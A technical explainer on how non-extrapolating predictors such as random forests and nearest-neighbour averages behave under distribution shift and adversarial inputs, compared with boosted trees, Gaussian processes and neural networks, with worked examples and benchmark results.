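# How robust are predictors that do not extrapolate? Tree ensembles and nearest neighbours under distribution shift and adversarial inputs

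## What separates a predictor that extrapolates from one that does not?

Supervised learning is the part of machine learning that builds prediction rules from training data, which are examples with known answers. Each example pairs an input, usually a list of numbers such as a flat's floor area and its distance from the nearest station, with a target, the answer that the rule should reproduce, such as the rent. The task is regression if the target is a number and classification if it is one of a fixed set of categories, such as fraudulent or legitimate.

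Models that make similar predictions on the training data can make very different predictions for an input unlike anything in it. A line fitted to the rents of flats between 30 and 90 square metres predicts that a flat of 900 square metres will have a rent far above any on record. An average of the rents of the most similar flats cannot be higher than the highest recorded rent or lower than the lowest. A model of this second kind is a non-extrapolating predictor, meaning that its output is always an average of training targets, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Its output therefore always lies within the training range, which is the interval from the smallest to the largest target in the training data.

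### How the common models make a prediction

A decision tree sorts inputs by a sequence of yes-or-no tests on single features, such as whether the floor area is below 52 square metres. The tests divide the input space into boxes, called leaves, and the tree predicts a constant in each leaf, the mean target of the training examples that fall there. The training algorithm picks each threshold so that the targets within each side are as alike as possible. freerangestats.info's *Extrapolation is tough for trees!* (2016) fits a tree to a hundred noisy points scattered around the line y = 3 + 0.3x. The tree predicts 4 for x below 11, then 9 up to x = 28, and so on in steps until x = 84, above which it always predicts 31.

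A random forest averages many such trees. It trains each tree on its own random resample of the training data and usually restricts each split to a random subset of the features, so the trees differ. Gradient boosting trains small trees in sequence. The first tree fits the targets, each later tree fits the errors that remain, and the model's prediction is the sum of the trees' outputs.

The k-nearest-neighbour method has almost no training step. For a new input, it finds the k closest training inputs and returns the mean of their targets. A kernel average uses every training example and gives each a weight that falls with distance. The user sets a bandwidth parameter to control how quickly the weight falls.

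Linear regression learns one slope per feature and an intercept. A neural network alternates linear steps with a simple nonlinear function, very often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

### The averaging formula

Forests, nearest neighbours and kernel averages share one form:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,y_i,\qquad w_i(x)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)=1.$$

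Here $y_i$ is the target of the i-th training example and $w_i(x)$ is that example's weight in the prediction at x. For nearest neighbours, the weight is 1/k for the k closest examples and 0 for the rest (*Is Supervised Learning Really That Different from Unsupervised?*, 2025). For a tree, each of the m examples in the same leaf as x has weight 1/m. A forest's weights are the mean of its trees' weights. Each tree's weights sum to one, so the forest's do too, as *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) notes. In a kernel average, an example's weight is its kernel value divided by the sum of all the examples' kernel values.

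The prediction cannot exceed the largest training target. Replacing every $y_i$ in the sum with that target cannot lower the sum, and because the weights sum to one, the new sum equals that target. By the same argument, the prediction cannot fall below the smallest training target. These bounds hold even though a tree's weights depend on the targets through the choice of splits, because any choice of splits still gives a mean of some training targets.

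Linear regression comes surprisingly close to this form. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, list it beside nearest neighbours and kernel methods as a "smoother", a model whose prediction is a weighted sum of training targets. With a single feature and an intercept, the weight of example i is

$$w_i(x)=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2},$$

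where $\bar x$ is the mean training input. These weights do sum to one. They are not all non-negative, though: when x lies far to the right of the mean, examples on the left have negative weight, and a weighted sum with negative weights can leave the training range by any amount. Boosted trees are a borderline case, since a sum of corrections carries no guarantee of non-negative weights either, and their output can leave the range.

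ReLU networks fail the condition more visibly. Such a network divides the input space into regions and applies one linear formula in each. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the formulas in the outermost regions continue indefinitely, because those regions are unbounded. This does not establish how soon the network's predictions become linear. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for very wide two-layer networks, the slope along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. In the paper's experiments, the predictions became nearly linear almost immediately, and straight lines fitted to them outside the training data explained more than 99% of the variation. The proof covers only ReLU. Rocha and colleagues warn against relying on intuition to extend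 it to smoother functions, though the GELU network they measured also reached large values on both sides.

The averaging step, much more than the trees, keeps a forest's predictions within the range of the training targets. *Local Linear Forests* (2018) keeps the forest's weights but uses them to fit a local linear regression around x instead of taking an average. The fitted slope means that predictions can fall outside that range.

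### A worked example

Let the training data be the eleven points x = 0, 1, ..., 10 with targets y = 2x, so the targets range from 0 to 20. The table gives predictions in the middle of the data, at x = 20, and very far from the data. The tree has one training point per leaf, and the forest is made of many such trees.

| Model | x = 5 | x = 20 | x = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10 | 20 | 20 |
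| Random forest | about 10 | about 19 | about 19 |
| 3-nearest-neighbour average | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Kernel average (Gaussian, bandwidth 1) | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Straight line | 10 | 40 | 2,000 |

The tree's last threshold is at 9.5, so every input above it falls into the leaf that holds x = 10, with target 20. The three neighbours nearest to x = 20 are 10, 9 and 8, and the mean of their targets 20, 18 and 16 is 18. The forest predicts a little under 20 because about 35% of random resamples omit the point x = 10, and a tree grown on one of those predicts 18 or lower. The line's prediction at x = 20 is a weighted sum of the training targets, with weights that run from about −0.59 for the point at x = 0 to about +0.77 for the point at x = 10 and are negative for all five points below x = 5.

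In the middle of the data, these models make nearly the same predictions. If y = 2x still holds at x = 20, the line is right there and the others are badly wrong, but the data don't guarantee that it holds. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, ran a similar comparison on a cubic curve with training inputs between −2 and 2. The linear model missed the curvature everywhere, the forest's predictions flattened at the edges, and a neural network with 100 hidden units fitted the training data almost perfectly but gave arbitrary predictions outside the training range. Shen and Meinshausen add that flat predictions are not necessarily a defect, since in some applications users want predictions that stay among observed values.

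### Three meanings of "interpolation"

The terms "interpolation" and "extrapolation" cause much confusion in this area because they can describe where an input lies, what a model can output, or how closely a model fits its training data.

The crudest test of whether an input lies within the training data is the bounding box, which checks that each feature, taken alone, is between its smallest and largest training values. A stricter test is whether the input lies in the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all training inputs. In data on people's height and weight, someone as tall as the tallest person and as light as the lightest is inside the box but probably outside the hull. Statisticians also call the region of input space that the training data cover the training support.

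Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that almost everything counts as extrapolation under the hull definition. They rely on a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones approaches one if N exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$ and zero if N is smaller. At d = 100 that threshold is about 11 trillion points. They found the same pattern in real images. Using ten randomly chosen dimensions of a trained image network's internal representation, at least 90% of test images from three standard collections lay inside the hull of the training images. With thirty dimensions, the shares were 14%, 0% and 1%. Since image classifiers work well regardless, they concluded that hull membership is a poor indicator of accuracy.

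Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes part of this. He found that most test points lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks. But he agrees that the hull is the wrong measure, and reports that closeness to the training data tracks accuracy better.

The dispute hardly matters for the comparison between forests and linear models. If nearly every new input lies outside the hull, a definition based on inputs classifies all models alike. A definition based on outputs still distinguishes them, because the weights in the averaging formula determine whether a prediction can leave the training range, regardless of the number of dimensions or where the next input falls.

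A correct answer can lie outside the training range even when every input lies inside it. A forest trained on sales with prices and quantities up to 10, but no sale worth more than 60, cannot return the correct 81 for nine items at a price of 9. *TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around such cases. It turns mathematical word problems into programs that generate tables of inputs and exact answers, and holds out the rows with the largest answers for testing. In the main setting, with 100 school-level problems, 96.2% of the test answers lay above every training answer, yet 82.3% of the test rows had all their main inputs within the training range. Random forests gave the correct rounded answer in 0.0% of cases, and a five-neighbour average did so in 0.1%. Linear regression was correct in 14.7% of cases. Nearly all of these came from the 14 problems whose rule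 was linear, where it made no mistakes, so the ability to extrapolate helped little when the model had the wrong form of rule.

In a third usage, unrelated to the other two, many researchers call a model "interpolating" when it reproduces its training targets without error, as *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015) does. A fully grown tree and a high-degree polynomial that passes through every training point both interpolate in this sense, but beyond the last point the tree's prediction stays constant while the polynomial's diverges to infinity.

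In classification, the output bound holds but gives almost no information. If the two classes are coded as 0 and 1, the average of training targets is an estimated probability, which must lie between 0 and 1 anyway. The bound does not determine which side of one half the estimate falls on.

### When the data change, and when somebody changes them

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The joint probability of an input x and a target y is p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) is how often the input occurs and p(y | x) is how likely the target is given that input. In a covariate shift, only p(x) changes. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that makes predictions from customers' socio-economic circumstances, and whose customer base changes over time. This is purely a covariate shift if each type of customer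 behaves as before, but if the same types of customer start to buy different things, p(y | x) has changed, which is a concept shift. The terms are used loosely, and people who work on data streams often call any change "concept drift".

The distinction between covariate shift and concept shift is not well defined outside the training support. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of concept shift can take arbitrary values there, because the training data do not determine p(y | x) for inputs that never occurred. They fix the definition by pairing new inputs with nearby training inputs and comparing the targets in each pair. The same problem arises in the y = 2x example. If the true target at x = 20 is 25, the relation may have changed, or it may always have levelled off after x = 10, where there were no training points.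 The line's prediction of 40 and the tree's prediction of 20 both rest on assumptions about a region without training data.

An adversarial input is one chosen by a person or an optimisation program to make the model err. The best-known examples are images with tiny changes, such as a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after an alteration too fine for a standard image file to store. But the change need not be small. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that an input counts as adversarial because an adversary supplied it. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) formally distinguishes perturbation-based examples, which must lie within a small distance ε of a real input that the model handles correctly, from unrestricted examples, which can be any input that the model gets wrong.

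A non-extrapolating predictor limits how far an extreme input can move its output, but a tiny change in the input can still change the decision. Suppose a lender uses the tree from the worked example and approves every applicant whose predicted score is at least 10. An applicant who reports x = 1,000,000 gets a score of 20, whereas the line would give 2,000,000. But the tree's output jumps from 8 to 10 at the threshold x = 4.5, so an applicant at 4.49 can turn a refusal into an approval by adding just over 0.01. The robustness radius at an input is the size of the smallest change that alters the model's decision, and the averaging formula puts no lower limit on this radius.

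## How tightly are the outputs of trees, forests and boosted models bounded?

The averaging formula keeps a forest inside the training range, but the forest's actual ceiling is often lower. Nigam (2024), in *ForeCal*, proves the range property leaf by leaf, and the same route leads to a sharper bound. Every input, however extreme, falls into exactly one leaf of a tree, so the tree predicts one of its leaf values, each a mean of training targets. A forest predicts the mean of B such values. If $m_b$ and $M_b$ are the smallest and largest leaf values in tree b, then

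$$\min_i y_i\;\le\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} m_b\;\le\; f(x)\;\le\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} M_b\;\le\;\max_i y_i .$$

The proof holds for any input x, including a typing error, a broken sensor's reading or an attacker's input. It requires leaves that hold means or medians, so it does not cover trees with a linear formula in each leaf. The bound also depends on the accuracy of the recorded targets. If someone enters a rent of 1,200 as 12,000, the range stretches to 12,000, and a fully grown tree will return that figure for similar flats. A forest dilutes the mistake, because about 37% of random resamples of a large dataset omit any given example.

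The inner bounds can be much tighter than the outer ones. In the y = 2x example, resampling lowers the forest's ceiling only from 20 to about 19, but a minimum leaf size has a larger effect. A tree grown on the full training data with at least m examples in every leaf cannot predict more than the mean of the m largest targets. With m = 5, this limit is (20 + 18 + 16 + 14 + 12)/5 = 16. People choose larger leaves to average out noise, but here the tree predicts at most 16 even at x = 10, where the recorded target is 20.

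### Predictions with several components

A multi-output tree predicts several numbers at once, such as next week's sales in each shop of a chain. Each leaf stores the mean target vector, so the averaging formula still holds, with the same weights $w_i(x)$ for every component. The prediction therefore lies in the convex hull of the training target vectors.

The hull is a stronger restriction than a separate range for each component. Suppose that every training target satisfies a linear equation a · y = c. Then, for any input,

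$$a\cdot f(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,(a\cdot y_i)=c\sum_i w_i(x)=c .$$

The same line holds with ≤ in place of the equals sign, so predictions also inherit linear inequalities, the simplest being non-negativity. O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, used both facts when they replaced one component of a climate model with a forest. The forest conserved energy exactly and never produced negative rainfall.

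The argument requires the same weights for every output. Separate forests for two products whose market shares sum to one will each predict a share between 0 and 1, but they split the data differently and can return 0.7 and 0.6, which sum to more than one. Predicting medians can also break the sum, although it keeps a single output within its range. If a leaf holds the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of each component is zero, so the predicted shares sum to zero. *Output-Constrained Regression Trees* (Tunç, Özese and colleagues, 2024) states its theorem for squared error and Poisson deviance, a loss for counts, because the mean minimises both.

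A convex hull can also contain vectors that no real case could produce. Tunç and colleagues give the example of a minimum order quantity. If customers must order either nothing or at least 100 units, the hull still includes an order of 50, the average of 0 and 100, which the supplier would refuse. Averaging can also break relations that involve products of the components. A sale of 9 items at a price of 1 and a sale of 1 item at a price of 9 each bring in revenue of 9. Their average is 5 items at a price of 5 with revenue of 9, but the correct revenue would be 25.

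Noise in the records weakens the guarantee further, because the mean of targets that break a constraint can break it too. In tests on synthetic data with added noise, Tunç and colleagues found that ordinary regression trees always produced infeasible predictions. They instead store in each leaf the best-fitting vector that satisfies the constraints. A single tree of this kind always makes feasible predictions, but the average of several trees is guaranteed to be feasible only when the constraints describe a convex set. Whole numbers do not form a convex set, for example, so trees that each predict a whole number of lorries can have an average prediction of 2.5.

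### Why boosting can leave the training range

A boosted model is a sum. Its prediction is

$$F(x)=F_0+\nu\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t(x),$$

where the base value $F_0$ is usually the mean target, $h_t$ is the t-th tree, and the learning rate ν scales down each correction. The leaves of $h_t$ hold mean residuals, the errors that remain after the earlier trees. The range proof therefore applies to each tree separately, with residuals in place of targets. *Generalised Boosted Forests* (2021), which boosts whole forests, notes the same limit at each stage. But no limit on the separate stages keeps their sum within the range of the original targets.

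Three training points are enough to show this. The input (0, 0) has target 0, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have target 10. Each tree makes one split, the learning rate is 1, and the base value is 20/3. The two features tie for the first split, and in the table the tie goes to the first feature.

| Number of trees | F(0, 0) | F(1, 0) | F(0, 1) | F(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
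| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 10 | 8.75 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 9.38 | 10 | 18.75 |
| Limit | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

A one-split tree uses a single feature, so the whole model is the sum of a function of the first feature and a function of the second. Therefore F(1, 1) = F(1, 0) + F(0, 1) − F(0, 0) at every stage. Once the model fits the three points, it must predict 10 + 10 − 0 = 20 at (1, 1), twice the largest target. The prediction there first exceeds 10 with the second tree, when the training errors are still as large as 2.5, so early stopping would not reliably prevent the problem. A forest trained on the same points cannot predict more than 10.

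The boosted model's prediction of 20 is right if the two features are independent causes whose effects add up, in which case the forest's prediction is far too low. If either cause alone produces the full effect, 10 is right. The training data can't show which is true because they contain no case with both causes present.

With more features, the overshoot can grow to any multiple of the largest target. Suppose there are d features, and the target is 0 at the origin and 10 wherever exactly one feature equals 1 and the rest are 0. Boosted one-split trees that fit these points predict 10d when every feature equals 1, which is 200 for twenty features. Deeper trees help with two features, because a single tree with two levels of splits fits the original three points and predicts 10 at (1, 1). With three features, however, boosted two-level trees already predict 15 at (1, 1, 1) after the second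 tree. Depth does not remove the problem in general, and boosted trees are usually shallow. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) gives a typical depth of 2 to 10.

With one feature, this cannot happen to a model that fits its training data. Thresholds lie between training values, so every interval between neighbouring thresholds contains a training input, and the model's output anywhere equals its output at some training point. With two or more features, leaves from different trees can overlap in a region that contains no training example. The point (1, 1) lies in such a region even though both of its feature values occur in the training data, so a check on each feature's range would not flag it.

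The only general upper bound on a boosted model's output is the base value plus the learning rate times the sum of every tree's largest leaf value. The smallest leaf values give the lower bound in the same way. In the three-point example, the upper bound tends to 20, and the model reaches it. More often the bound is loose, because there may be no input that reaches the largest leaf of every tree. For example, one tree may have its largest leaf at x < 3 and another at x > 7.

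*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) applies the same inequality to all inputs within a fixed distance of a given point. It adds up the lowest leaf value reachable in each tree, which takes time proportional to the number of leaves. The exact extreme is much harder to compute. *Tight Mixed-Integer Optimization Formulations for Prescriptive Trees* (2023) reports Mišić's 2020 proof that finding the best input for a tree ensemble is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the ensemble. This is also true of forests, but the training range always bounds a forest's output and takes almost no computation to find.

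### What happens along a ray that leaves the data

If an input moves from $x_0$ in a fixed direction v, it is at $x_0 + tv$ after distance t. Each test in a tree compares one feature with a threshold, and that feature either stays fixed or moves one way, so the answer to the test changes at most once. Since a tree has finitely many tests, the input eventually enters a leaf and stays there however far it moves. Tree-growing algorithms usually consider thresholds midway between neighbouring training values, as *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) describes. With such thresholds, the prediction is constant once all the moving features have passed beyond their training ranges. This holds for boosted trees too. In the three-point example, the boosted model predicts 20 at both (1, 1) and (1,000, 1,000), while a plane fitted to the same points predicts 20,000 at (1,000, 1,000).

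In *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019), astronomers used a forest to predict a planet's radius from other properties of the planet and its star. They raised the star's mass above the training maximum of 2.8 solar masses with the other inputs fixed, and separately lowered the star's temperature below the training minimum of 2,560 K. The forest returned the upper or lower radius it had already reached within the training sample.

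The constant is the value in the outermost leaf, which need not be an extreme of the training range. If the target rises and then falls across the data, that value can be low or middling. The other features still affect the prediction, so even at a stellar mass far outside the training range, the forest predicts different radii for planets that differ in other respects.

A Gaussian process has a different default. It treats the unknown function as a random draw and uses a kernel k(x, x′) to describe how closely the function's values at two inputs go together. With a prior mean of zero and noise-free targets, its prediction is

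$$m(x)=k(x,X)\,K^{-1}y,$$

where k(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs, and K holds the kernel values among the training inputs themselves. The most common kernels fall to zero with distance. Every entry of k(x, X) then vanishes, and the prediction returns to zero, or to whatever prior mean the user chose. In the y = 2x example, such a process predicts 0 at x = 1,000. A kernel average with the same kernel predicts 20, because it divides by the sum of the kernel values and so keeps its weights summing to one. The return to the prior depends on the kernel, though. A linear kernel grows with distance and gives a straight line.

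Very wide neural networks fit the same formula with a kernel that depends on the architecture, called the neural tangent kernel. Xu and colleagues used it to prove their theorem on linear extrapolation. For a two-layer ReLU network f, any direction v from the origin and any step h > 0,

$$\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big)-f(tv)}{h}\;\longrightarrow\;\beta_v\qquad\text{as } t\to\infty ,$$

and the gap between the two sides falls below ε once t is of the order of 1/ε. The limiting slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and on the training data. The proof assumes squared loss, infinite width, a particular random initialisation and infinitesimally small training steps.

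A network of this kind can be right far from the data only if the target is nearly linear along each ray. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. The researchers also proved that, given enough data, the network recovers a linear target everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some features had only one sign in training or one feature never varied. The worked example does not meet the theorem's condition because its training inputs run from 0 to 10 and none lies below zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee even for y = 2x.

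Rocha and colleagues measured how a network's output outside the training range depends on its activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. They fitted networks with one hidden layer of 64 units to y = x² for x between −3 and 3, so the largest training target was 9. Outside that range, the ReLU network continued at roughly its final slope. The network with sigmoid activation, an S-shaped function that flattens on both sides, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, so its output was bounded, but at more than twice the largest training target.

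GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. The trained GELU network diverged in both directions, with slopes of 5.50 and −5.93, although a single GELU unit grows on one side and fades to zero on the other. The network had 34 units that grew to the right and 30 that grew to the left. It returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200. Of the 15 GELU networks that Rocha and colleagues trained at different widths, 14 diverged in both directions. In the other, every unit grew to the right, so the output levelled off at a constant on the left.

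The table lists these results alongside the outputs that the arguments above imply for other models trained on the same data. The true value at x = 200 is 40,000.

| Model | Output at x = 200 |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process (Gaussian kernel, prior mean 0) | 0 |
| Random forest | at most 9 |
| Sigmoid network | about 20 |
| GELU network | about 1,100 |
| ReLU network (slope 6 beyond x = 3) | about 1,190 |

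Rocha and colleagues argue that a model is exact outside its training data only if its formula has the same structure as the process that generated the data. A ReLU network trained on y = |x| on both sides of zero extrapolates almost without error, because the network and the function are both piecewise linear. The structure must also appear in the training data. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but one trained on only three teeth does not reproduce the other forty-seven. By the same criterion, a forest is correct far from the data only where the target has become constant.

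Not all neural networks diverge. In experiments on eight shifted datasets, Kang and colleagues found that networks with high-dimensional inputs drift towards a constant prediction. Rocha and colleagues therefore limit their claim to regression networks without normalisation.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, give a proof for one kind of normalisation. A layer norm rescales the numbers within a layer to mean zero and variance one. For infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU networks without it, they construct training sets for which the expected output grows without limit. A single layer norm anywhere in the network keeps the kernel value k(x, x) below some constant C, and the expected output then has a finite bound for any training set. For n training points, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

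$$|m(x)|\;\le\;\max_i|y_i|\,\sqrt{\frac{nC}{\lambda_{\min}}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. (The published formula puts the largest target inside the square root. That cannot hold for large targets, since doubling every target doubles the prediction.) With n = 100, C = 1 and $\lambda_{\min}$ = 0.01, the bound is 100 times the largest target in absolute value, so it rules out infinity and little else. It also depends on how training proceeds. Ziomek and colleagues prove that networks with layer norm can fit the training data perfectly and still have no common limit on their outputs. A forest's bound holds for every random seed and every choice of splits.

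A tighter bound does not imply smaller errors. Ziomek and colleagues trained models to predict a measure of protein structure on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger ones. All models explained about 60% of the variance on the small proteins. On the larger ones, networks with a layer norm explained 50%, a plain network explained 31%, and XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, explained 27%.

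### Why the range argument does not protect class decisions

A class probability lies between 0 and 1 whatever model produces it. A boosted classifier adds its trees' outputs to get a score s, which it usually converts to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Neural networks commonly use softmax to do the same for several classes. If the numbers in the three-point example were such scores, the overshoot from 10 to 20 would raise the probability from 0.99995 to 0.999999998 and leave the decision unchanged. A ReLU network's scores can grow without limit far from the data, but its probabilities still only approach 0 or 1, so the harm is unwarranted confidence.

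The training range therefore matters when someone uses the predicted number itself, as a price, a dose or a score to maximise. For example, a lender might multiply a default probability by a predicted loss. The probability lies between 0 and 1 whichever classifier the lender uses, but limiting the predicted loss requires a non-extrapolating predictor or an explicit cap.

Nigam used the range property in calibration, which corrects a classifier's probabilities to match observed frequencies. Calibration is a regression problem whose answers must lie between 0 and 1. A forest trained on frequencies always stays within those limits, while a boosted regression may return 1.1 and need a further correction. Across 43 datasets, the forest cut the median calibration error by 76%. Isotonic regression, which Nigam also tested, keeps to the range too because it predicts averages of training targets,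 so Nigam's claim that forests are unique among modern methods in this respect is too strong. Isotonic regression cut the error by 74% and did less damage to the ranking of cases.

A single tree can change a forest's decision. Suppose 51 of the 101 trees in a forest classify a payment as fraudulent. If a slight change to the payment moves it into a different leaf in one of those 51 trees, the average vote can fall from 0.505 to 0.495, and the forest then classifies the payment as legitimate.

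## Does the model show that an input lies outside its training data?

A forest that returns about 19 for both x = 10 and x = 1,000 would do less harm if its output distinguished the two inputs in some other way. Users look for a warning in the share of trees that vote for a class, the spread of the trees' predictions, or the quantiles of the training targets that share a leaf with the input. All of these depend only on which leaves the input reaches. Once the input is past the last threshold in every tree, moving it further changes neither the leaves nor these signals.

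Suppose a bank trains 100 trees to classify payments by amount alone, and the largest training payment is €1,000. The bank trains each tree on a different resample of the payments, so the leaf for the largest amounts differs between trees. Most training payments in that leaf are fraudulent in 62 trees and legitimate in the other 38. The fraud share, which is the fraction of trees that predict fraud, is therefore 0.62 for a payment of €1,000 and also for one of €1,000,000. If the largest training payments were more consistently fraudulent, both might get 0.97. A bank whose staff review only payments with shares between 0.4 and 0.6 would not review the million-euro payment in either case.

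The spread between trees behaves the same way. In the y = 2x forest, the trees' predictions have a standard deviation of about 1.3 at x = 5 and about 1.6 at x = 10, where some trees were trained without the last data point. It is still 1.6 at x = 20 and x = 1,000. If y = 2x still holds there, the forest's error is 21 at x = 20 and 1,981 at x = 1,000.

Trees disagree more when an input combines features in an unusual way. Suppose large flats in the rental data always have many rooms, so some trees split on floor area and others on the number of rooms. For a huge flat with a single room, the trees that use area predict a high rent and the others predict a low one. But if a flat has ten times the area and ten times as many rooms as any on record, all the trees agree on a high rent.

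This may explain why disagreement does well in some tests. *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (2020) found that disagreement between separately trained boosted models detects foreign inputs far better than total uncertainty, which also includes noise in the targets. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) describes such a test, which takes foreign inputs from an unrelated dataset and draws every categorical feature at random. Random draws produce combinations that are rare in training, so good detection there does not imply that disagreement grows with distance from the training data.

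### Why ReLU classifiers become more confident

A neural classifier computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each class k, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the largest probability tends to 1 along almost every ray from the origin. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, all of them convex. A ray cannot leave a convex region and come back, so it eventually stays in one region. There, the score of class k at αx is $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$, a straight line in α. If k* is the class with the steepest line, its probability is

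$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\ne k^*}\exp\big(\alpha\langle v_l-v_{k^*},x\rangle+a_l-a_{k^*}\big)}\;\longrightarrow\;1\qquad\text{as }\alpha\to\infty,$$

because every exponent tends to minus infinity. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same slope vector in a region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a trained network. Confidence need not rise all the way: if another class is ahead at the edge of the data, confidence falls until k* overtakes it.

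Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function (RBF) networks do the opposite. Their scores are weighted sums of kernel values that shrink with distance from the training points, so far away all the scores approach zero and every class gets nearly the same probability. The table compares the three behaviours in an invented two-class example. The difference between the ReLU network's scores is 0.5 at the edge of the data and grows by 0.2 per unit of distance d. For the RBF network, the difference is $0.5\,e^{-0.01d^2}$.

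| Model | Confidence at the edge | 10 units beyond | 50 units beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest (62 of 100 votes) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ReLU network | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.99997 |
| RBF network | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

A kernel average also uses kernel values that shrink with distance. Their sum becomes tiny far from the data, which would show that an input is far away, but the average divides by that sum and so removes the evidence.

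Dividing a ReLU network's scores by a constant is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but the network still becomes highly confident at a greater distance from the training data. To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Most of the scaled inputs are not valid images because their pixel values are too large, and the theorem does not apply directly to inputs with fixed limits. But the CIFAR-10 network also had an average confidence of 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, compared with 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images.

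Extra training on noise, including a search for the most misleading variants of that noise, lowered the model's confidence on house numbers to 0.26, but its confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other objects.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

In regression, a model can express uncertainty as a prediction interval. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of cases, and its coverage is the share of cases in which it does. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measures the coverage of 12 methods on seven public datasets. It tests each method on a random split, a soft shift and a hard shift. In the soft shift, the test inputs lean towards one end of a variable but still overlap the training data. Every method was tuned only on the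 training side of the split, and every experiment was run with five random seeds.

On five datasets, the hard shift was pure extrapolation, such as concrete older than any training specimen or a power plant on days hotter than any in its training data. On the other two, the test inputs overlapped with the training inputs, but their relation to the target changed. One covered jet engines with a fault absent from training. The other covered an air-quality sensor that stayed in use through the winter, although its training data ended before December.

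The Energy dataset contains simulated buildings and their heating loads. Lawal and colleagues trained models on buildings with up to 25% glazing and tested them on buildings with 40%. Coverage was 0.02 for a quantile forest, for boosted trees that predict quantiles (LightGBM) and for boosted trees that predict a mean and a spread (NGBoost). In one run, the quantile forest predicted an average load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, exactly its prediction at 25%, while the observed average was 25.4. Its intervals did not shift either, so the gap of 2.6 put almost every true value outside them. On the Yacht dataset, where a hull's resistance rises steeply above the training speeds, every tree-based method that always gave an interval had coverage of 0.00.

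The next table gives averages over all seven datasets. Widths and errors are fractions of the full target range. The last three columns are for the hard shift.

| Method | Coverage, random split | Coverage, hard shift | Interval width | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.186 |
| LightGBM quantiles | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.190 |
| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.185 |
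| Split conformal (boosted trees) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.180 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.362 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.209 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.214 |

The tree-based methods had smaller errors than the neural ensemble but worse coverage. The ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. For the tree quantile methods the correlation was about 0.22, so stretching all their intervals by a common factor would not make the widths informative. No family was reliable, and coverage averaged 0.46 over the five extrapolation datasets and the 11 methods that always give an interval. Lawal and colleagues detected no systematic difference in the methods' ranks, but they had only seven datasets, some of them simulated.

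### Why calibration does not repair the intervals

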